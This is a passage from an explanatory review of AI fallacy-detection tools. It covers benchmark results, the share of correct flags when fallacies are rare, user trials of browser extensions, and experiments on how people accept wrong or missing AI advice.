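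To address this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of nearly identical arguments, one sound and one fallacious. In one pair, a man has not eaten for 12 hours. The sound version concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. Because a detector that reacts to the word "so" cannot tell the two apart, training on the pairs pushes it to use the connection between reason and conclusion. After training, the detector wrongly flagged 26.7% of the sound arguments, down from 64%, and caught 95% of the fallacies, up from 84%. F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose by only 0.4 points, so that benchmark barely reflected the improvement.

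The retrained detector still mistook worries about who funded a study for personal attacks, and it missed some plain appeals to pity. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a single training run and from test arguments that Singh selected and lightly reworded. Two tools built on the same model could also differ a great deal if their instructions differ. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, wrongly flagged 74% of the sound arguments when the prompt only asked whether there was a fallacy, but 19% when the instructions were more careful.

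Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, suspected that detectors make these errors because they recognise a common pattern of argument without testing whether the argument is a good one of its kind. They draw on the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who catalogued more than sixty such patterns, called schemes, each with critical questions that a good argument can answer. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the person really is an expert and is speaking within their field. The cardiologist talking about hearts meets both conditions, unlike the pop star.

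Existing benchmarks could hardly show whether detectors mistake sound arguments for fallacies that use the same scheme, because they contain few such arguments. Among 183 items labelled as free of fallacies in four data sets, two annotators found only three that used one of the relevant schemes correctly. The researchers therefore had a language model write sound arguments with the same scheme and topic as known fallacies. A detector trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 17% of that benchmark's own sound comments but 59% of the new arguments. As a control, the researchers added arguments on the same topics that used a different scheme. The detector labelled 86% of these with the fallacy that matches the different scheme and only 0.4% with the original fallacy, so it had learned to recognise schemes but not to judge whether an argument uses them correctly.

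Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model in the study, had a milder form of the problem, flagging 24% of the benchmark's sound comments and 38% of the new arguments. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, the model flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary comments. Asking a model to name a fallacy may therefore make it more likely to flag sound arguments, which would be a problem for tools designed mainly to name fallacies. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a tool that allowed it might do better. Human judges confirmed that 67 of 72 sampled arguments were sound, but the arguments were machine-written, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating these figures as error rates for real pages.

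### Checking the explanation with a proof

A tool could also check whether the model's explanation supports its label. ForEx, a system by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), does this with Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A model names up to three fallacies in a statement and explains each one. ForEx then translates each explanation into Lean. If the code fails to run, another model uses the error message to repair it, up to four times. Lean then checks whether the label follows from the explanation's premises.

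One test statement was that very strange things are happening on planet Earth. The model's explanation amounted to a rule that a claim is a faulty generalisation if the evidence is vague, the claim is unspecific and the conclusion is broad. Lean confirms that the label follows if those three conditions hold. It does not check the rule or the judgement that the statement meets the conditions, both of which came from the model. The tag on the iPhone message would also pass, given a rule that citing what other people own is an appeal to popularity, but the proof would not address whether the parent's wish for her daughter to fit in makes a difference.

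Huang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 107 statements about climate change. Roughly nine in ten of the models' proposed labels passed the proof check, but only about two in ten both passed and matched the human label. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels, but most statements had only one human label, so many of its proposals could not match.

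Some of the human labels also look wrong, at least when the sentence is read alone. One example is a sentence saying that US emissions of several pollutants fell almost 70% between 1970 and 2014. All 15 models labelled it a faulty generalisation, but the human annotators labelled it an attack on the person, though it mentions no person. The annotators may have seen the surrounding article. In such cases, we can't infer much about the detector from a low score.

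### How many flags are right on an ordinary page

Even if a detector scores well, most of its flags can be wrong when fallacies are uncommon. Suppose that 10 of 100 passages are fallacious, and that a detector catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. On average, it will flag 8.5 fallacious passages and 13.5 sound ones, so only 39% of its 22 flags will be right. On a benchmark where half the passages are fallacious, 85% of the same detector's flags would be right.

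The table repeats the calculation for the best Touché entry on the original comments and for a much better detector, one that matches the winning entry's rates on the rewritten texts.

| Detector | Flags that are right if half the passages are fallacious | If 10% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 15% | 85% | 39% | 10% |
| Best on original comments: catches 78%, wrongly flags 17% | 82% | 34% | 9% |
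| Much better: catches 96.5%, wrongly flags 5% | 95% | 68% | 28% |

If one passage in ten is fallacious, about a third of the much better detector's flags are still wrong. For nine in ten of its flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of sound passages. The Touché rates come from sound arguments that the organisers chose because they resemble fallacies, so a detector might wrongly flag fewer sound passages in ordinary text.

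There is some evidence of how common fallacies are in newspaper comments, though nobody knows their true share for every kind of page. Yeh and colleagues had one of their experts label 500 comments from the New York Times. Llama 3, a small model, flagged 87% of the comments containing one of the eight listed fallacies, and 16% of the comments it flagged contained one, which is its precision. It therefore flagged more than five comments for each one that contained a listed fallacy, so fewer than a fifth of the 500 can have contained one. GPT-4o, the strongest model in that 2024 test, had a precision of 21%, or 52% if any kind of fallacy counted.

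When ten of 100 passages are fallacious, the first detector in the table classifies about 85 of the 100 correctly. A reader who called every passage sound would classify 90 correctly but never find a fallacy, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to a tool's usefulness. The detector is more reliable when it leaves a passage unmarked than when it flags one. About 98% of the passages it leaves unmarked are sound, although 90% of all the passages are sound to begin with.

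Readers can improve on these figures by checking the flags. If Omar reviews all 22 and is right 60% of the time, he will accept about five of the right flags and five of the wrong ones, raising the share that is right from 39% to 49%. If he were right 80% of the time, the share would rise to 72%. This assumes that his mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is doubtful. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to provoke known human errors. In models that ranked higher for general ability, a larger share of the wrong answers were ones that people typically give. The study tested the models' own reasoning, not their judgement of other people's arguments. But if the pattern carries over, Omar will tend to make the same mistakes as the detector and so fail to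 notice them.

### Is there a correct answer to detect?

All these figures treat the labels as correct, but trained people often disagree about them. The two experts who checked CoCoLoFa, both with doctorates in linguistics, disagreed mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy, and less about which one. Their agreement on whether a comment was free of fallacies was only 0.28 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, one expert marked a fallacy in a comment that said the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy means, while the other saw a legitimate point about democracy. When Helwe and colleagues asked four other people to label 20 of their texts, the average F1 was 0.75 for detecting fallacies and 0.19 for identifying the exact type.

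However, the labels are not arbitrary. Two raters who checked 60 of Singh's test arguments agreed on 88% of them. Designers can also allow for disagreement, as MAFALDA does by accepting alternative labels. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a similar approach for Italian social media posts, where labels for 20 fallacy types can overlap.

Some disagreement comes from how a fallacy is defined. Helwe and colleagues define it as an argument whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion. That definition makes it fallacious to conclude that a man who has not eaten for 12 hours is probably hungry, which Singh gave as an example of a sound argument. Everyday reasoning rarely offers guarantees, and standard formal logic also allows some inferences that people generally reject, such as that if you are obliged to tell the truth, you are obliged to tell the truth or lie.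 *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to reason at length usually accept such inferences, and that instructions to judge by everyday standards only partly corrected this. The study tested four open models and did not test fallacy detection, but a tool built on such a model might apply a standard that its readers do not share.

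Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci argued in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015) that this problem has no easy solution. Hardly anyone commits a fallacy defined strictly enough that every instance is plainly bad reasoning, but a definition loose enough to fit what people actually say also covers many reasonable arguments. In the iPhone message, the parent did not say "everyone has one, so it must be right to buy one", which would be a strict appeal to popularity. A loose definition would count any mention of what other people own, but in this case that may be relevant. The rewritten Honda complaint also fits their argument, since the organisers had to exaggerate what the commenter said to make the fallacy plain.

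Walton's critical questions can help because they address what a particular argument needs, but one must first decide which scheme the parent is using. If she is treating popularity as evidence that iPhones are good for children, the question is whether the other parents had good reasons for buying them, and the message gives none. If she is choosing a means to an end, the questions are whether an iPhone would help her daughter fit in, whether something cheaper would do, and whether it would interfere with other aims, such as sleep. Her message doesn't answer these either, but people leave a lot out of short messages. The second reading fits better because she states her goal, and on that reading her argument is incomplete rather than fallacious.

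In *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treated an argument's strength as a matter of degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. On their account, an argument is as strong as the change it should make to a reasonable person's beliefs. That change depends on what she believed before and on how many times likelier the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio.

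Suppose the parent thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a girl without an iPhone would be left out at this school. She then learns that everyone there has an iPhone. If this is three times as likely at a school where such girls are left out, the odds become 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The same fact might be only 1.2 times as likely if iPhones were the best phones for children, so a 20% chance of that being true would rise to 23%. These invented figures show how one fact can support one conclusion fairly well and another hardly at all. They also help explain why annotators disagree, since people with different background beliefs should differ in how convincing they find the same argument. Highlighting can't show any of this, because a sentence is either highlighted or not.

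A contestable flag may still be useful, as Omar's was. Yeh and colleagues recommend that human annotators give a reason for each label, and a reader who sees the reason can dispute it. Disputing a reason takes time and ability, though, and even Omar may lose patience if six flags in ten are wrong. Helwe and colleagues say that nobody should use models trained for this task to flag a text as fallacious without checking by hand, and in a browser extension only the reader can check. A question such as "Would an iPhone help her fit in?" is safer than a tag because it is worth answering whether or not the parent's argument is a fallacy.

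## Trials of fallacy-flagging tools with readers

Benchmarks test only the detector, but with a browser extension the reader makes the final judgement. To find out how well people judge with a tool, researchers have to watch them use it. Few have done this with tools that flag fallacies, and the four recent trials described below had between 16 and 80 participants each. One scored people's answers as right or wrong. The others mostly recorded how people used the tool and what they thought of it.

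### An early device that checked for evidence

In *Wearable Reasoner*, Danry (2020) tested a wearable device that told users whether an argument came with supporting evidence. It did not look for named fallacies. One mode indicated only whether the claim was supported, while the other, called "explainable", also gave a sample of the evidence if there was any. The device's program classified arguments with an average accuracy of 90.5%, according to *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, an article on the technology site Hackster.

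In a trial of MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner*, participants judged arguments on divisive social issues. According to the project's web page, they rated how far they agreed with each claim, how reasonable they found it, and how willing they were to donate to an organisation that backed it. When the tool gave explainable feedback, they agreed more with claims that came with evidence than with claims that did not, and found them more reasonable.

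This is a gain only if the evidence is good. The parent's message about the iPhone gives the reason that everyone at school has one, so a device of this kind might well class it as supported and make it seem more reasonable than it is. We also can't tell from the ratings which people weighed the evidence and which simply trusted the device. In the explainable mode, users saw some of the evidence twice, and the repetition alone could have made supported claims more convincing. The MIT Media Lab hoped that such a device would teach people to become more rational over time, but the improvement it reports was in people while they were receiving the feedback.

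### Reading forum threads with highlights

Lim and colleagues tested Iffy-Or-Not on 18 people, most of them with university degrees. Each person first tried the extension on a Reddit thread about climate change, then read two posts of 300 to 350 words, one with the extension and one without it. The posts were arguments about population decline, weight loss, children's access to the web, and AI taking people's jobs. Participants had 15 minutes per post to choose the two most dubious highlights and write a message about each one for future readers. They could search the web in both cases.

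Readers started an average of 4.06 searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the extension puts ready-made search queries next to each highlight, and these account for the increase. With the extension, readers clicked on about 1.5 of the ready-made queries and worded about 2.5 searches themselves, typing about 1.5 into Google and one into the extension. That is slightly fewer than the 2.89 they typed into Google without it. The extension got people to look more things up, which is useful even if a highlight is wrong, but it also did part of the work of deciding what to look up.

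The extension had no clear effect on mental load. On a standard questionnaire, participants scored 60.2 with it and 64.7 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 3. Lim and colleagues later write that the extension helps to reduce mental load, but these results are too uncertain to support that claim.

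The trial also cannot show whether people would notice highlights in ordinary reading, because the task was to choose among them. The instructions for reading without the extension also mentioned highlights. If the passages were highlighted in that condition too, the trial tested the extension's other features, not the effect of highlighting.

Thirteen of the 18 participants found the task easier with the extension, but their messages changed little. One person dismissed a claim as "hysterical" with the extension and another claim as "oversimplistic" without it, adding a link both times. Lim and colleagues compared the style of the messages but did not grade their reasoning, so the trial did not measure how accurately people reasoned with the extension.

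Few participants opened the explanations of the fallacies. In interviews, they said they had already learned the five fallacies while trying out the extension. They generally took a highlight to mean that something might be wrong with the passage, without thinking of a particular fallacy. This counts against the idea that flags teach by example, because most of the lesson is in the explanation, and readers who never open it see only highlighted text.

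One participant nevertheless said, "I can pinpoint certain statements by myself," and no longer felt a need for the extension. That may have been true, but the remark came at the end of a single two-hour session. Another participant asked for a switch to turn the highlights off, because "I don't want to immediately know the fallacies". This person evidently wanted to look for fallacies first and compare afterwards, which would also have let the researchers measure unaided accuracy. The participant who feared that readers would stop thinking for themselves described something close to the "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled items more because other items carry warnings.

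Three participants admitted to the fallacy fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because an argument for it is fallacious. One of them said it was "easy to dismiss something as false if it contains a fallacy" and was sure they had done so. Most of the others said they had avoided it, but people who make this mistake may not notice, so three is probably a minimum. A better test would be to flag a bad argument for a true claim and ask people how likely the claim is before and after they see the flag.

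People who enjoy effortful thinking used the extension less. Use had a correlation of −0.59 with need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of that enjoyment. Lim and colleagues suggest that the extension is more helpful to people who enjoy such thinking less, but those people did not like it significantly more or find it significantly more useful. The same correlation would appear if they were relying on it to do more of their thinking.

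### What "84% accurate" meant

Lim and colleagues described the extension to participants as 84% accurate. The figure came from their test of the detector, a small Llama 3 model from 2024. They gave the model 531 fallacies from the LOGIC collection and 99 items without a fallacy. It flagged 519 of the 630 items and named the right fallacy in 84% of those.

The items without a fallacy were statements of scientific fact from a website. Such statements give no reasons for a conclusion, so they are hard to mistake for bad arguments. Judging by the published counts, the model flagged only about four of them. The test contained no sound arguments, which detectors often flag by mistake. In the CoCoLoFa test, most of the New York Times comments that a small Llama 3 model flagged contained none of the listed fallacies. The posts in the trial came from r/changemyview, a forum where people defend their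 opinions, so they resemble newspaper comments more than science facts.

Thirteen participants said they were sceptical of the 84% figure, and only one said it increased their trust. Lim and colleagues do not report whether the highlights on the four posts were correct, so we can't tell how sceptical participants should have been, or whether accepting a highlight showed good judgement or over-reliance.

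### Sorting arguments with a chatbot's hints

Kutepova and Al-Khatib asked 60 students and recent graduates in the Netherlands to read ten short arguments and say whether each one contained a fallacy, and why. Another 20 people judged the same arguments while talking to a GPT-3.5 chatbot that gave a hint if they typed "Hint". The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.76 without the chatbot and 0.90 with it.

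F1 does not directly count correct answers on sound arguments. The published precision and recall for each set of arguments can be used to calculate how many answers of each kind were right. The last column of the table shows the score for answering "fallacy" every time.

| | 60 people without the chatbot | 20 people with the chatbot | Always answering "fallacy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacies recognised | 303 of 420 (72%) | 131 of 140 (94%) | 100% |
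| Sound arguments wrongly called fallacious | 82 of 180 (46%) | 22 of 60 (37%) | 100% |
| Share of all answers that were right | 67% | 85% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Seven of every ten arguments were fallacious, so a person who answered "fallacy" every time would have had an F1 of 0.82, higher than the group that worked alone. Two of the 20 people with the chatbot did this. But the chatbot group as a whole was not just more suspicious, since it caught many more fallacies without mislabeling a larger share of the sound arguments.

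Both groups had trouble with sound arguments, and the difference between 46% and 37% could be due to chance. One sound item said that mandatory vaccination would limit the spread of flu and protect vulnerable people. Kutepova and Al-Khatib suggest that people's opinions on such subjects affected their answers. Mistaking sound arguments for fallacies would do more harm on an ordinary page, where most passages are sound. If 10 passages in 100 were fallacious and people made errors at the same rates, only about 22% of the passages that the assisted group called fallacious would actually be fallacious, compared with 15% for the group without the chatbot.

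It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. Kutepova and Al-Khatib recruited the two groups separately and required a strong record on earlier tasks only for the chatbot group, whose members might have done better even without the chatbot. The chatbot also had instructions to ask for more detail when an explanation was too short or unclear, while the other group could write as little as they liked. In that other group, people who wrote longer explanations tended to perform somewhat better (a correlation of 0.325), so asking for fuller explanations could have helped even without hints.

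The hints alone probably do not explain the gain. People asked for one in 22.5% of cases, or about 45 of the 200 judgements. Of those hints, 16 concerned sound arguments, which leaves about 29 for the fallacies. The chatbot group recognised 131 of the 140 fallacies, but would have recognised about 101 at the other group's rate. For hints to explain that difference, nearly every hint about a fallacy would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Kutepova and Al-Khatib mention a possible placebo effect, in which people did better partly because they believed an AI was supporting them.

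Copying is also an unlikely explanation, because the chatbot was not supposed to reveal whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5 also had an F1 of only 0.82 when it judged the arguments by itself. If people had copied its answers on a random subset of the arguments and judged the rest alone, they would have scored roughly between 0.76 and 0.82. Either the conversation made people reason better or these people were better at the task to begin with. The researchers could have found out which by randomly assigning people from one pool to the two conditions.

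GPT-4o alone scored 0.92 on the same arguments, slightly above the 0.90 for people using the chatbot, so a stronger model might not have needed the people. Kutepova and Al-Khatib nevertheless write that the models fell short of people and AI working together. They cite an F1 of up to 0.96 for the assisted group, but that figure is an average over the separate types of fallacy and leaves out sound arguments, so nobody could lose points by wrongly calling one fallacious. The comparison between 0.92 and 0.90 is also rough, because at least some of the models' scores appear to be averages over both fallacious and sound items, unlike the people's.

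If a model judges these arguments as well as readers given hints do, there is little reason to involve readers for the sake of accuracy. The case for hints then depends on what readers learn from them, which the trial did not measure.

### Questions for students and flags for news readers

*FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension with 16 high-school students. When the extension finds a suspected fallacy in a news article, it shows a question in a small box beside the passage. The designers wanted questions that did not suggest their own answers. The students found the extension easy to use and said the questions stimulated critical thinking. They generally would not have asked such questions without it.

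The extension looks for fallacies without waiting for a request, which its designers think is unusual. For a review in *The Proactive Gap*, Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues (2025) screened 951 entries from the Chrome and Firefox stores and found 34 extensions that use language models to process web pages or what users type. The designers describe existing extensions as reactive because the user has to take the first step. A reactive tool is of little use to someone who does not suspect that anything is wrong.

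The students would not have asked the questions themselves, which is a good reason to build such a tool. It also means that they began without the habit the tool is supposed to encourage. They might pick up the habit by seeing many examples, or they might learn to wait for the box to appear. Researchers could find out which by giving them an article without the extension a few weeks later and seeing what they ask about it.

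Skeptik's trial was larger but relied mainly on people's opinions. Fan and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States, who spent an average of 24 minutes looking at prepared examples and answering a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the tool's fallacy detection 4.14, its highlighting 4.21, and its explanations and corrections 4.00. Questions about the language model, including how far people trusted its results, averaged about 3.74. The trial had no comparison group. Fan and colleagues asked participants whether the tool helped them detect misinformation and understand fallacies, but did not test whether they could do either.

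People can also rate a tool highly when its flags are doubtful. One case study uses an *Economist* article about the Iowa caucuses, the local meetings where party members choose candidates. Skeptik labelled one sentence in it a hasty generalisation. The sentence says that extreme cold can make the problem worse and that a blizzard is forecast, which is a modest claim about one possible cause, not a generalisation from a small sample.

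Fan and colleagues also showed their case studies to five experts. One said that Skeptik "caught some things that I don't necessarily think I would have caught", which counts in its favor only if those things were fallacies. Another, who mainly studies Chinese propaganda, said they knew little about misinformation on the Iowa caucuses or climate change. Experts who don't know the topic can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but they are less able to notice a wrong flag.

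The researchers checked the flags indirectly, by running the detector on 3,825 articles that analysts at the company Ad Fontes Media had rated for reliability and bias. Articles with more flags per thousand words tended to be rated less reliable (a correlation of −0.30) and more biased (0.27). The correlation with reliability accounts for only about 9% of the variation in those ratings, though ASU News' *When facts aren't enough*, an article from the researchers' university, calls the trend striking. A detector that reacted to angry or partisan wording could produce the same pattern without recognising any fallacies. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the fallacies their tool detected are really in the articles.

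Fan Lei, who led the project, told ASU News that the goal was not to tell people what to think. Researchers could easily test whether Skeptik's cautious wording leaves the verdict to the reader. They could add some deliberately wrong flags, show half the readers the cautious wording and the other half a plain statement, and count how many wrong flags each group accepted. If the cautious group accepted just as many, the wording would make the flags more polite but do little to leave the verdict to readers.

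### Feeling more critical and judging better

The participants' own reports are weak evidence of better judgement. Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested a similar extension on about 500 people. It highlights propaganda techniques in news articles, several of which are also fallacies, such as offering only two options when there are more. People with access to the tool said they were more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better than other participants at identifying propagandistic statements. The people who felt more critical while using Iffy-Or-Not or FallacyCheck could also have felt that way without judging arguments any better.

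Tutoring tools have had similar evaluations. The 20 people who tried LFTutor rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5), but Shi and colleagues did not then ask them to find fallacies on their own. None of the trials described here reports how well people later judged new arguments without the tool, so they cannot show whether the tools improved or reduced people's unaided accuracy.

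Adding such a test would not require a huge trial. Half the participants could practise on articles with flags and half on the same articles without them, and everyone could then judge 20 new arguments alone. If people's true accuracy typically varies by about ten percentage points around their group's average, 35 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between average scores of 60% and 70%. That is 70 people in all, fewer than the 80 Kutepova and Al-Khatib recruited. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 140 in each group.

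The new arguments would have to include many sound ones. In the mix that Kutepova and Al-Khatib used, people who had learned only to call every argument fallacious from a tool would have raised their accuracy from 67% to 70%. If half the arguments were sound, the same people would score 50%.

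## Experiments on wrong and missing AI advice

Trials of fallacy-flagging tools rarely recorded which flags were wrong, so they provide little evidence about how readers respond to wrong flags. Experiments on AI advice in general can be more informative because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Most of these experiments use puzzles, trivia or news headlines rather than arguments, so their results may not fully apply to fallacy flags.

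### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, while studying how people use automated aids in settings such as aircraft cockpits. They described errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong alert or recommendation, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because no alert pointed to it. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it often missed the event and did worse than students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations even when their instruments, which were always correct, showed otherwise.

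A reader using a flagging tool makes an error of commission if she accepts a flag on a sound argument, such as the one about online shopping in remote areas. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a fallacy because the tool did not mark it. Iffy-Or-Not does not check for hasty generalisations, so its users might miss the one in the post that dismisses all dentists after one botched filling. Missing it counts as automation bias only if they would have noticed the flaw without the tool. Measuring omission errors therefore requires a second group that reads the same text without the tool.

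Wrong fallacy flags could be harder to resist than wrong cockpit alerts. The students in the simulator could check the aid against instruments that were always right, but a reader can check a flag only against her own judgement of the sentence, and she may be using the tool because she doubts that judgement.

### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their predictions in advance. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked on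 each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

In the main part of the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and solved 46% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had access to it and solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right and 32% of those on which it was wrong. Accuracy therefore rose by about 25 percentage points with correct advice and fell by about 15 with incorrect advice. People with access opened the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

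People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65% for those without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. Someone who has just accepted several wrong fallacy flags may therefore feel surer of her judgement than someone who read the page without AI.

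Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they count surrender in 73% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave the chatbot's answer would have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure because it includes a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

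The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving roughly half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. When the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles under time pressure and 80% with unlimited time, so correct advice offset much of the effect of the time limit. When it was wrong, they solved 12% under time pressure and 20% with unlimited time. But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

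In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without the reward and feedback rejected 20%. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

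Even so, wrong advice did a good deal of harm. People with the reward and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles they did alone and 46% of those where the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points. People without the reward and feedback went from 42% to 31%, a loss of about 12. The careful participants did better in every condition, but they also had more correct answers of their own to lose. These estimates are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

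People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, resisted wrong answers better, as did those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition also opened the chatbot less, and such people used Iffy-Or-Not less too. An optional tool may therefore have the most influence on the people least inclined to check it.

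A chatbot that supplies the whole answer to a puzzle does more of the reasoning than a flag, which points to a sentence the reader can examine. But flags often appear unrequested, whereas participants had to open the chatbot. The tempting wrong answers resemble a common kind of wrong flag. Phrases such as "experts say" could easily mislead a reader who has just learned about appeals to authority, as they mislead detectors.

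### When having the chatbot pays

The results of the first experiment can be used to estimate how reliable a chatbot has to be before it helps people on average. Suppose it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles. Correct advice adds 25 points to accuracy and incorrect advice takes away 15, so the average change is

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15.

The change is zero when 25*p* = 15(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 15/40, or 37.5%. If the chatbot were right on 90% of the puzzles, people would gain 21 points. If it were right on 30%, they would lose 3. Because people opened the chatbot only about half the time, the break-even point applies to having it available, not to whether a particular answer is worth following.

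People who solve 46% of the puzzles alone could benefit from a chatbot that is right on only 40%. Someone who copied its answers without regard to difficulty would need it to be right on 46% to break even. The actual break-even accuracy was lower, partly because people rejected some of the wrong answers. They may also have consulted the chatbot mostly on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway, where bad advice could do little harm.

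The break-even point therefore depends on how well people do alone. The table shows this point, calculated from the percentages Shaw and Nave report. The first row shows 36% instead of 37.5% because it is based on unrounded losses and gains.

| Participants | Correct alone | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
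| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

A chatbot that was right on 45% of the puzzles would have helped the people in the first two rows and harmed those in the third. So a tool that helps weak readers may harm strong ones, even if both use it the same way.

These calculations assume that the gain and the loss stay the same however reliable the chatbot is, but Shaw and Nave tested only a chatbot that was right about half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people might stop checking it, and the loss from each wrong answer would then be more than 15 points. If it were nearly always wrong, people might stop opening it, and it would do less harm.

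The 37.5% is a value of *p*, which covers every item on which people could get advice. On a page where one passage in ten is fallacious, 39% of flags would be right, but that figure covers only the marked passages, so comparing it with 37.5% does not show whether flags are worth having. For the same detector, *p* would be about 85%, which is still below the score of a reader who calls every passage sound.

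The break-even point doesn't measure skill either. A person might gain 21 points from a good chatbot and end the session better, worse, or no different at such puzzles. In the second and third experiments, everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot, but it came at a random point and served as a baseline, not as a test of what they had learned.

### Noticing that the advice is bad

People can adjust to an unreliable tool only if they find out that it is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with a chatbot built on GPT-4.5 and instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot was right on all of the first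 four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others.

On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Of the students it had advised correctly, 95% switched to its answer, as did 61% of those it had consistently misled. The students were very unsure about this question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, the misled students had not come to ignore the chatbot, even after it gave four wrong answers in a row and they saw the correct answer each time.

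People did not learn to distrust a consistently wrong chatbot unless they were shown the correct answers. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who received this feedback accepted a consistently right chatbot's position 67% of the time and a consistently wrong chatbot's position 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that a good record gave a chatbot no advantage in that case.

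Readers of flagged articles are nearly always like the people who got no feedback. The extension does not tell them later that a flag was wrong, and where experts disagree there may be no agreed answer. Readers are therefore unlikely to learn from experience how far to trust a tool. But the percentages probably exaggerate the danger. The chatbot was trying to persuade people and could answer their objections, and in another of the experiments, conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. A tag with a 30-word explanation is closer to the bare statement.

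Shaw and Nave measured only whether answers were right or wrong, so they could not tell whether the chatbot discouraged people from admitting they did not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this question with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because these seldom appear in the text used to train language models. The AI advice was nearly always wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

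In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for it declined only 6%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a flag does, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When people in that experiment earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the share still fell from 39% to 7%. In the experiment that asked about confidence, when no money was at stake, people working alone reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100, and people with access to advice reported 76. Those with access to advice answered only 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those working alone.

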